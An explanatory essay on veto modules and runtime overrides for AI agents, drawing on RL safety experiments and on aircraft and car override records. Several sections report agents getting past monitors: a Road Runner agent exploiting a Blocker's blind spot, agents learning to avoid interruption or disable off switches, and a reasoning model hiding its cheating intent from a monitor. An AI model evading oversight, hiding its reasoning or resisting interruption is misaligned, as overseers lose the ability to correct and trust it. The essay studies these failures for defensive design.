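Evolution shaped animals' planners and defences together over many generations, selecting both by whether the animal survived and reproduced. Mineault and colleagues attribute animals' ability to balance feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating to about 500 million years of this process. Developers, by contrast, often add a veto module to an existing policy and may replace that policy a few months later. The module's threshold may not suit the new policy. Evolution also tuned defences through the deaths of animals whose defences failed, a method developers can use only in simulation.

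An animal's defences protect its own body, or sometimes its young, and the danger usually produces something the animal can sense. A veto module mostly has to prevent harm to others. Deleting a customer database doesn't hurt the agent, and the command may look the same as one that clears out test data. Telling them apart requires information about what the data is and who depends on it. A simple fixed rule doesn't contain this information. A large language model has much of it but is more likely to make the same mistakes as the policy. Brains don't show how to avoid this trade-off, because their built-in detectors evolved for dangers that a simple detector can recognise.

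A policy may also represent more than its monitor can. The cortex can likewise represent far more than the brainstem, and people sometimes exploit this difference. Diet soda, for example, triggers an innate liking for sweetness without supplying the sugar. But a person who fools their own defences usually bears the consequences, whereas an AI policy loses nothing when its monitor approves a harmful command. Training may even reward the policy for a harmful shortcut that the monitor does not detect.

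Developers have some advantages over evolution. They can inspect every parameter of a veto module, and Mineault and colleagues point out that this may reveal faults that behavioural tests miss because nobody thought to test for them. Developers can also lock the module so that neither the policy nor further training can alter it, which no animal can do with its midbrain. But if the module evaluates an action using the policy's own description of it, the policy can still influence the result without changing the module's parameters.

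Developers can copy a working veto module to thousands of agents, but every copy has the same blind spots. An attacker who finds a harmful command that gets past one copy can use it against all of them. Mice of the same species, by contrast, differ in how readily they flee, so a predator that surprises one may fail with the next.

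## Simulation and training experiments: learned policies with a fear or blocking module

Experiments are needed to show how well a design suggested by the brain works. Several research groups have attached a fear signal or a blocking module to a learned policy in simulation and counted the accidents. Most of them used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring reward. A policy that learns this way may adapt to the module that checks it, so the experiments can also show what it learns from having its actions blocked.

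### A fear signal that chooses the driver

In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car two policies, a long-term one for ordinary traffic and a short-term one for emergencies. A fear signal modelled on the connection from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex determines which policy controls the car.

At each step the program takes an action that the long-term policy proposes and imagines what would follow. Several neural networks roll the traffic scene forward, each estimating the chance of a collision and how uncertain its own prediction is. The program averages their estimates and combines them:

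fear = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, so fear rises both when a crash looks likely and when the networks' predictions are uncertain.

One frightening moment is not always enough to change the driver. The fear signal feeds two running totals, which Rong and colleagues name after the brain chemicals norepinephrine and serotonin:

nervousness ← a × nervousness + b × fear

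calmness ← c × calmness + d × (1 − fear)

The emergency policy takes over when nervousness outweighs calmness. The program learns the four constants, but suppose they are all 0.5 and the two totals are weighted equally. After a long quiet stretch with a fear of 0.1, nervousness is 0.1 and calmness is 0.9. If fear jumps to 0.8, nervousness rises to 0.45 and calmness falls to 0.55, so the long-term policy keeps control. If fear is still 0.8 one step later, about a tenth of a second, nervousness reaches 0.625 and calmness drops to 0.375, and the emergency policy takes over. Like the weak connection between the colliculus and the PAG, this arrangement filters out brief signals but delays the response.

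In an emergency the program looks for nearby cars that are closing in and calculates how hard the car must brake:

braking = closing speed² / (2 × (distance − safety margin))

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a distance of 30 metres and a margin of 5 metres, the required braking is 2 metres per second squared. At a distance of 15 metres, it is 5. Among the actions that brake at least that hard, the program then picks the one closest to the proposed action, so this is an override. In ordinary traffic, fear only biases the choice. The program subtracts fear from the expected reward and tries to keep average fear below a limit.

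An earlier design, FNI-RL, also bases its fear signal on the amygdala. As Rong and colleagues describe it, FNI-RL trains one agent to earn reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and a second agent to raise that fear by disturbing the first. FNI-RL computes fear as a fixed function of the current state, so a car ten metres behind a truck gets the same fear value whether it is about to brake or accelerate. Brain-SAD can tell these two actions apart because it predicts the results of each. But it uses the same prediction networks for both the fear signal and the long-term policy, so if they fail to predict a car cutting in, the error affects both.

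### What the fear signal added

Rong and colleagues tested the design in a traffic simulator, at intersections without traffic lights. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision.

| Method | One car turning suddenly | Two cars turning suddenly | Six intersections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-SAD | 97.56% | 97.11% | 94.00% |
| FNI-RL | 96.67% | 93.48% | 92.22% |
| Best of the other methods tested | 97.29% | 96.67% | 88.89% |

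Each figure is an average over three rounds of 150 episodes. In the test with two sudden turns, Brain-SAD had 13 crashes in 450 episodes and the best competitor had 15. The policies were still learning during these episodes, so the figures measure accidents during training, not the performance of trained policies. Rong and colleagues had to reproduce the competing methods themselves, and another team might have tuned them differently. The test with six intersections included only three competitors.

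Brain-SAD has a fear signal, but Rong and colleagues call its driving "somewhat aggressive". In the test with two sudden turns, it finished faster than all 14 competitors. Its median time to collision, or how soon the car would hit its neighbour at current speeds, was 1.1 seconds, shorter than for 12 of the competitors.

They also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. These are the results with one sudden turn:

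| Version | Episodes without a collision | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.56% | 22.3 s |
| Long-term policy alone | 97.33% | 29.8 s |
| Long-term policy alone, without the fear cost | 93.56% | 29.8 s |
| Emergency policy alone | 93.33% | 23.3 s |
| Emergency policy alone, without its braking and steering limits | 82.00% | 26.4 s |
| Both policies, chosen without imagined futures | 96.00% | 28.6 s |

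Adding the emergency policy to the long-term one prevented about one crash in 450 episodes and saved more than seven seconds per trip. Most of the safety came from the fear cost, which biases the long-term policy, and not from the override. When the program chose between the policies without imagining the future, which Rong and colleagues compare to choosing at random, it had six more crashes than the long-term policy alone. The difference is small, but it suggests that an override that takes control at the wrong moments can be worse than having no override.

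The switching rule is trained partly on whether episodes ended in a crash and partly on reward. A driving program can reasonably learn that it needs its emergency policy less often. In a veto module, training the rule this way would let the policy indirectly change the check on it, as the flexible weight does in the model by Mahajan and colleagues.

### A robot that avoids a good path

Fear that builds up from experience can also outlast its usefulness. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) simulated a robot that looks for food on a ten-by-ten grid. Some of the food is poisonous or missing, and the robot can't tell until it gets there. After a bad meal, it leaves a trail of bad memories, which raise the penalty for crossing those squares. A planner then picks the route to the next meal with the lowest total penalty.

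The detours are short in the two examples with figures, although Howard describes the result as a phobia that produces "long detours". In one, the robot took 12 moves instead of 10 to reach the same food, and bad memories made up 40.5% of the cost of its route. In the other, it took 5 moves to reach one piece of food when another was 4 moves away, and bad memories made up 35.6% of the cost. The robot's log leaves bad memories out of the cost of the direct routes, so it doesn't show how close either decision was.

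These two moments from a simple simulation show how a learned penalty can keep an agent away from a usable path, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does over a longer period. As with a clinical phobia, avoidance keeps the robot from getting new evidence.

Howard also warns that if fear rises after a scare and then fades, the robot may switch back and forth between a short risky route and a long safe one even though nothing around it has changed. The examples don't show this fault. The suggested remedy is to use two thresholds, one for switching to the safe route and a lower one for switching back. Brain-SAD switches policies at a single value, so a fear signal hovering near that value could make it alternate rapidly between the two. With two thresholds, the emergency policy would keep control until the danger had clearly passed.

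### A shield for a water tank

The developer of a shield writes a formal safety rule, and a program works out in advance which actions could break it, so the shield doesn't have to learn what is dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as an example to explain the method.

The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A learned policy operates the valve within these limits, with the goal of saving energy.

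The developer writes the rule in a formal language and adds a rough model of the tank, which contains little more than the limits on the flows. The program turns these into a game in which, on each turn, an imaginary opponent chooses the flows and the controller opens or closes the valve. It then searches the game's 602 states for those from which the controller can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

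| Water level | Proposed action | Worst level after three seconds | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 litres | Open the valve | 99 litres | Allow |
| 94 litres | Open the valve | 100 litres | Block |
| 4 litres | Close the valve | 1 litre | Allow |
| 3 litres | Close the valve | 0 litres | Block |

The shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres because the valve could not close again in time, even though opening it breaks no rule at that moment. A check covering only the next second would have allowed it. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that must slow down long before it reaches a cliff. In a coding agent, the corresponding check would stop the command that switches off the backups as well as the deletion that follows.

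The shield blocks an action only if some course of events in its model would break the rule. It still causes false alarms, because it blocks opening the valve at 94 litres even when someone is running a bath and the level would have stayed safe. A looser model causes more false alarms because it allows for more possibilities. If the model is wrong, the shield can also miss real violations. For example, if a fault let in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof that the shield works covers only tanks that match the model.

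A developer can put the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe ones. In the second arrangement, the policy can submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield chooses an action itself. The policy can thus influence what happens after a block but cannot change the safety rule.

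Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, on robots in two grid mazes, on a simulated car driving round a block and on *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game. The shielded policies kept to the rules throughout, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding sped up learning in most cases and left the *Seaquest* score unchanged. However, the *Seaquest* shield had the advantage of reading the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, whereas the policy received only the screen image.

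*Follow the STARs* (2025) applies shields to policies that are already trained. It extends the rules beyond what must never happen to include what must keep happening, such as a robot returning repeatedly to its charger. Brain-SAD's emergency policy (2026) also replaces a risky action with the nearest acceptable one, but it uses a braking formula and has no proof that a safe action will always remain available.

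For most AI agents, the obstacle is stating the rule formally. "The tank must not overflow" is easy to formalize, but "Delete only the branches the user meant" is hard because the server's state does not include what the user meant.

### A blocker that copied a person

A person can point out bad actions even when nobody can write a rule against them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games while one of the researchers watched and blocked what they had defined as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the agent's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The researchers chose these because an overseer can prevent them at the last moment without being good at the game.

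After about four and a half hours the person stopped, and a neural network trained on their decisions took over. This Blocker checked the agent's actions for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. When it blocked one, it substituted a safer action and penalized the agent. The researchers set its threshold low enough to avoid misses, accepting false alarms as long as the agent could still learn the game.

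Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and in *Road Runner* the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

The first Blocker for *Road Runner* failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a new way to exploit a loophole in the game. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker had stopped the usual form of this trick and deaths had been rare, but the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training examples presumably contained little that looked like this, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among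 the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The agent didn't need to understand the Blocker to get past it. It tried many actions at random, and when the Blocker missed a death that earned reward, learning reinforced the actions that led to it. A test that ended after ten million frames would have missed the problem. But a Blocker can work when the harm is simple. In *Pong*, it kept several other agents from causing any catastrophes, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

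The method also needs examples of the harm, and a safer agent supplies fewer of them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

time = seconds per decision × actions watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For *Pong* this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 actions. If the researchers had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Training a policy to be safe can therefore make it harder to train the module that guards against its remaining mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, using agents that seek out catastrophes, which a developer can do in simulation.

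### Why penalties did not replace the block

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether punishment alone was enough to prevent catastrophes. After the person had left, they let some agents carry out catastrophic actions and penalized them heavily each time. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was bigger than anything the agent could earn by continuing to play. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped.

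To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent in *Pong* attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still active.

| Agent in *Pong* | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|
| Still learning, with some randomness in its choices | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always taking its preferred action | 0.079 |
| No longer learning, with some randomness | 0.003 |
| No longer learning, always taking its preferred action | 0 |

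The attempts became less frequent when learning stopped. Removing randomness from an agent that was still learning did not reduce them, so randomness doesn't explain them. An agent that rarely sees a danger gradually overwrites what it learned about that danger, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. A policy that passes a safety test may therefore fail the same test after more training on something else, so a veto module has to stay in place while the policy learns.

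### When interruptions distort learning

A policy can learn to avoid human interruptions if they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it receives nothing. If there is no penalty for the walk out, these interruptions cut the average reward for a trip from 1 to 0.5. That is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry. Another agent might learn to disable its off switch for the same reason.

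Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning to act as if it will never be interrupted again. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. For example, if a robot is switched off while trying to carry a box, its record shows that it switched itself off, not that it tried to carry the box and failed. Whether interruptions still distort learning depends on how the algorithm uses what happens after an action to evaluate that action.

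*Q-learning* adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action available next. *Sarsa* adds it to the discounted value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose that carrying a box is worth 1, shutting down is worth 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 0.9, even if a person shuts the robot down half the time, because carrying a box remains the best action available there. Sarsa gives it 0.9 after a trip without a shutdown and 0 after a trip with one, or 0.45 on average. If sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going out, while the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

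The proof requires that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect, because an agent that was always interrupted might never find out what lies beyond the interruption. The chance of failure shrinks as the agent gains experience. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, it is one in ten after 100 visits to a situation and one in a hundred after 10,000. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, keeps this requirement. Occasional failure may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for a veto module that guards against deleting a customer's only database. There the developer has to block the deletion every time and give up the guarantee that the agent will learn the best possible policy. This is a small loss, because the agent doesn't need to learn what reward the deletion would have brought.

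Many modern agents learn by neither of these methods. Developers often train language models, for example, with policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these among the methods that are not safely interruptible, though a modification can sometimes fix this. It also provides a small simulated world for testing whether an agent uses a button to prevent its own interruption, which a safely interruptible agent would not do.

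Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out how several learning methods respond when a supervisor changes an agent's actions. They distinguish two ways an agent can get round the supervisor. It can steer towards situations where the supervisor intervenes less, for example by hiding, or it can shape its proposed actions, or even its internal workings, so that they don't trigger an intervention.

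| Learning method | Steers away from supervision | Shapes its proposals to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Sarsa, judging by the next action the agent intended | No | No |
| Sarsa, judging by the next action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which keep whatever variant earns most | Yes | Yes |

The two versions of Sarsa show that the outcome depends on whether the effect of the intervention enters the calculation of value. Researchers had thought it depended only on whether a method learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. The proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for each situation and action, so they don't guarantee that a large neural network will behave the same way.

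An agent that is indifferent to the block, learning as if its actions had gone ahead, doesn't learn to evade the module. But it also has no incentive to stop proposing harmful actions, so it depends on the module permanently.

### Training on the block

When a blocking module stops an action such as a deletion, the developer has to decide whether the policy should learn from it. The developer can leave the policy's parameters unchanged or also penalise the policy in training for proposing the deletion. Such penalties favour whatever the module doesn't detect, which includes harmful actions as well as harmless ones.

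Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a language model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass the tests without solving the problem. When training also penalised reasoning that gave such plans away, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Judging the model by its written reasoning would therefore have overstated the improvement. Baker and colleagues advise against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. The experiment shows what can happen when developers train against the signal they use for monitoring, but it used a penalty rather than a veto, so it doesn't show that blocking has the same effect.

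The shielding experiments compared penalizing the policy for a blocked action with giving it the reward that the substitute action earned. In the larger maze, the only version that found the best path used ranked proposals without penalties. The shield is still necessary with either method. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that penalties don't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, while a policy that gets the substitute's reward never has to learn to avoid them.

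Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from the training data can introduce a bias. Suppose a coding agent tries 100 harmful shortcuts. The veto module blocks 90, and the other 10 succeed and earn a reward. If the developer discards the blocked attempts, the only shortcuts left in the data are the rewarded ones that the module missed. Training on them would teach the agent to get past the module, even though the developer never punished it for being caught. The developer would need a different check on the attempts that got through before rewarding any of them.

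A policy can also learn by imitating the correction. Rong and colleagues train their emergency policy to produce the safe action that the program substituted for the policy's own. Howard proposes something similar for faults like the phobic detours. A small set of readable rules, called a governor, would sit between the policy and the robot's motors and veto actions that break hard limits. The policy would learn to copy the governor's decisions, and the governor would shrink to a few basic checks as the policy improved. Unlike a penalty, which only marks an action to avoid, imitation shows the policy what to do instead. Howard has not tested the proposal, and the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues found in *Pong* is a reason not to shrink the governor while the policy is still learning.

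## Field records: automatic overrides in aircraft and cars

Fighter aircraft and ordinary cars have had automatic overrides for years, so there are records of what these systems do outside a simulator. In most cases, a human pilot or driver fills the role of the AI agent's policy, and the override takes control when a crash looks imminent.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In *runtime assurance*, a complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, and a simpler one takes over near danger. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, the *Simplex architecture*, in 2001. Complex software usually performs better, but nobody can check all of it, so Simplex lets it run only while a simple, well-checked controller could still rescue the system. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose backup flight software used the control laws of the older 747.

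The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a Simplex system as a monitor, a backup controller and a switch between the two controllers. Engineers have to verify these parts but not the complex controller, which makes the design attractive for learned policies that nobody knows how to verify. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in words is:

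- if the proposed command leads to a state in the safe set, carry it out
- otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, during which the robot covers 1 metre. At 11.5 metres from the wall, the command to keep going would bring the robot to 10.5 metres, so the monitor allows it. At 10.5 metres, the same command would bring it to 9.5 metres, too close to stop in time. The monitor therefore switches to the backup, and the robot stops half a metre from the wall.

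The safe set excludes states that are harmless now but from which the system can no longer avoid harm, much as the water tank's shield prevents a valve from opening if it could not be closed in time. Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, or the system can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and keep the last one that worked. According to the survey, the second method does not require proof beforehand that the backup is always safe, because the system keeps one safe escape until it has found another.

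The backup also limits how freely the complex controller can act. Engineers may be able to prove recovery from only some of the states the backup can handle, in which case the system switches too early and raises false alarms. Another kind of safety filter avoids abrupt switches by adjusting each command just enough to keep it safe, but this takes more computation and can make the controls "chatter", or jump rapidly back and forth. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, kept the switch but gave a mobile robot several backup controllers to choose from depending on the situation, which widens the range of states from which at least one can recover. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and also when its main controller was a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

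Most such systems check for immediate physical dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether the vehicle can still complete its task after a command, for instance whether it can reach its checkpoints on its remaining budget. The same kind of check would suit a coding agent halfway through moving a database.

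### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a runtime assurance system for fighter aircraft. It guards against flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when the pilot is disoriented, focused on a target or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

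The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls the nose up, a manoeuvre its designers fixed in advance. Then it hands control back to the pilot.

The designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that includes its fighter units, adds that the system should activate only when a ground collision requires it. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because a pilot whose system fails to act is no worse off than a pilot without one, whereas a system that takes the controls at the wrong moment could itself cause a crash. Pilots would also have good reason to switch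 off a system that kept interrupting them.

Auto GCAS meets the second requirement by waiting until the last possible moment. Suppose an F-16 is descending at 100 metres per second and would lose 240 metres during the recovery. With a 30-metre margin, the system takes over at 270 metres, so a pilot who dives at a target and pulls out at 400 metres never notices it. If the system acted two seconds sooner, it would take over at 470 metres and interrupt the attack.

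Waiting reduces false alarms because it gives the pilot as much time as possible to pull up first. The forecast also becomes more accurate because it covers less time. By the last moment, hardly any conscious pilot would be on that path on purpose, so the probability of a crash is close to one, far above any reasonable threshold for acting. The delay does no harm as long as the recovery still works, but it leaves little room for error. An outdated terrain map or a slower pull-up than the system expects could make the recovery fail.

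With a coding agent's delete command, waiting until the last moment brings no better evidence unless the module goes and looks for some.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An earlier count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* was 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Confirming that estimate would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the saves.

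The individual saves are convincing, however, because an investigator can extend the recorded flight path and see that the aircraft would have hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee pilot who lost consciousness under heavy g-forces and survived because the system carried out its manoeuvre. It is usually harder to show what a blocked command would have done.

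The pilot can overrule the system, as Defence Blog notes, but has to do so deliberately. If the pilot does nothing, the override goes ahead, which protects an unconscious pilot. The pilot, whose counterpart in an AI agent is the policy, therefore makes the final decision. This is reasonable in an aircraft because a conscious pilot wants to avoid a crash as much as the system's designers do. An AI agent may have no such stake in the outcome, so the user or the developer should hold the equivalent control.

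### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking applies the same idea to cars. Cameras, radar or both track what is ahead, and the car brakes if a collision looks imminent and the driver hasn't responded. It has a far larger record than Auto GCAS. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study in which a partnership of carmakers and the US government combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes.

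MITRE reports that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for model years 2021 to 2023. A later MITRE analysis found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. People chose which cars to buy, and careful drivers may be more likely to choose ones with emergency braking. Even so, a reduction of about half in such a large sample is strong evidence that the override prevents crashes.

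For pedestrians and others outside a vehicle, the reduction was only 9%. The brakes are the same, so the difference probably lies in detection and timing. A pedestrian is smaller than a car, may step out from the side and is hard to see at night. An override with an effective response can still prevent few accidents if it detects the danger too late.

### Braking for nothing

A car that brakes without cause may be hit from behind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has investigated several carmakers over reports of such braking. The totals come from Carrier Management (2024) for the Honda CR-V and Accord, from NHTSA for two other Honda models, and from Consumer Reports (2026) for a group of Hyundais.

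| Vehicles | Number on the road | Reports | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 |

This comes to about 1.6 reported crashes per 100,000 vehicles for the CR-V and Accord and about 1 per 100,000 for each of the other two groups. The Hyundais were from the 2025 and 2026 model years, though, so they reached that rate in much less time. All these numbers are uncertain because many drivers never report a false stop, and some reports may describe stops that were justified. They can't be compared directly with the number of crashes that automatic braking prevents, but they give no reason to think that false stops come close to cancelling the benefit.

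False stops may do more harm in heavy trucks. NHTSA counted 347 incidents in Daimler trucks, and 24 of them involved a crash, about one in 14, compared with one in 61 for the CR-V and Accord. Truck operators may report only the more serious incidents, but a truck that stops suddenly on a motorway is also a large obstacle for the vehicles behind it.

Hyundai recalled its cars in May 2026 because they could brake earlier than the driver expected. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, which Hyundai filed with the regulator, describes the camera software as "conservatively tuned". The system could correctly detect that the car was getting close to something and still intervene while the driver had time to slow down or steer round it. Auto GCAS avoids this by waiting longer to intervene. Hyundai's remedy was a software update.

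The Honda cases show how hard it can be to establish what went wrong. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. In April 2024 NHTSA moved its CR-V and Accord investigation to the stage required before it can demand a recall. Two years later a jury sided with Honda in a lawsuit by owners. Honda had argued that a system can be imperfect without being defective, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. Some owners said they had stopped driving their cars, although, as the Miami Herald (2026) points out, a button turns off the automatic braking. A developer of a veto module can avoid part of this kind of dispute by recording the evidence behind every intervention, so that anyone investigating a user's complaint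 can trace the cause.

NHTSA (2026) investigated reports of "phantom braking" in 2021 and 2022 Teslas, which it distinguishes from emergency braking. Drivers reported that it happened while cruise control or one of Tesla's driver-assistance features was on. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. The regulator found no collisions among almost 26,000 reports and closed the case in June 2026. A false alarm does much less damage when the response is mild and the person affected can cancel it at once.

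Tesla switched from using radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and some of the data fitted that change. Many complaints mentioned shadows on a sunny road. A shadow can look like an obstacle on camera, but it doesn't reflect radar. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports to the regulator fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

### A stricter rule and a later deadline

Almost all new light vehicles in the United States have automatic emergency braking, so the political dispute is about how well it must work. In May 2024 NHTSA issued a standard that requires the system to operate at up to 90 miles per hour and to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests, and gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Carmakers objected that the tests would lead to more unnecessary braking (Automotive News, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say*,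 2024). A lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration then left the rule in doubt (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

The carmakers' objection has some basis in physics. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour and about 101 metres from 90. At the higher speed, the system has to distinguish a stopped car from the shadow of a bridge at four times the distance, when the evidence is weaker and the driver still has more time to react without help. Better sensors can compensate for the weaker evidence, but lowering the threshold for braking can't.

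On 24 November 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed to move large carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. In its preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous for everyone on the road. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

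### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst failure of an automatic override in recent years, on Boeing's 737 MAX, killed 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS acted when a sensor beside the nose indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

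The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The sensor in use failed on a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, falsely indicating a steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again when the pilots raised it, until they could no longer pull out of the dive, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* recounts.

MCAS originally used data from only one of the two sensors. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, later required it to use both. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the designer must decide what the system does when they disagree. The redesigned MCAS stays off in that case, because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If the checks in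 a veto module guarding the only copy of a database disagree, the module should instead block the deletion, because a delay there does little harm.

MCAS also had too much authority. A single nose-down push would have been manageable, but the software could repeat it without limit for as long as the false reading lasted. After the redesign, it acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. A designer therefore needs to limit the total effect of repeated interventions as well as the size of each one. For example, a module that restores an earlier version of a file whenever a log indicates tampering could erase a day's work through many small corrections if the log is faulty.

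Boeing relied on pilots to correct any MCAS error, but it had concealed the system's existence from them. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that such a delay could be catastrophic, Fortune (2020) reports. A person who is supposed to correct an override races against it, just as the stopping process races against a key press. The designer therefore has to measure how long people take to respond when the fault surprises them.

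MCAS's failure shows why Auto GCAS puts "do no harm" first. Without MCAS, the faulty sensors would not have pushed either aircraft into a dive. But the failure isn't evidence against emergency overrides in general, because MCAS was meant to adjust how the aircraft handled, not to rescue it from an emergency.

### Why a general agent is harder to protect

Instruments can measure an aircraft's height and a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and a formula or a short simulation can turn those measurements into the time left before a crash. But no instrument measures how close a coding agent is to deleting something its user needs. Even with good instruments, emergency braking does much worse with pedestrians than with cars, so a module that has to judge a user's intentions will probably make more mistakes.

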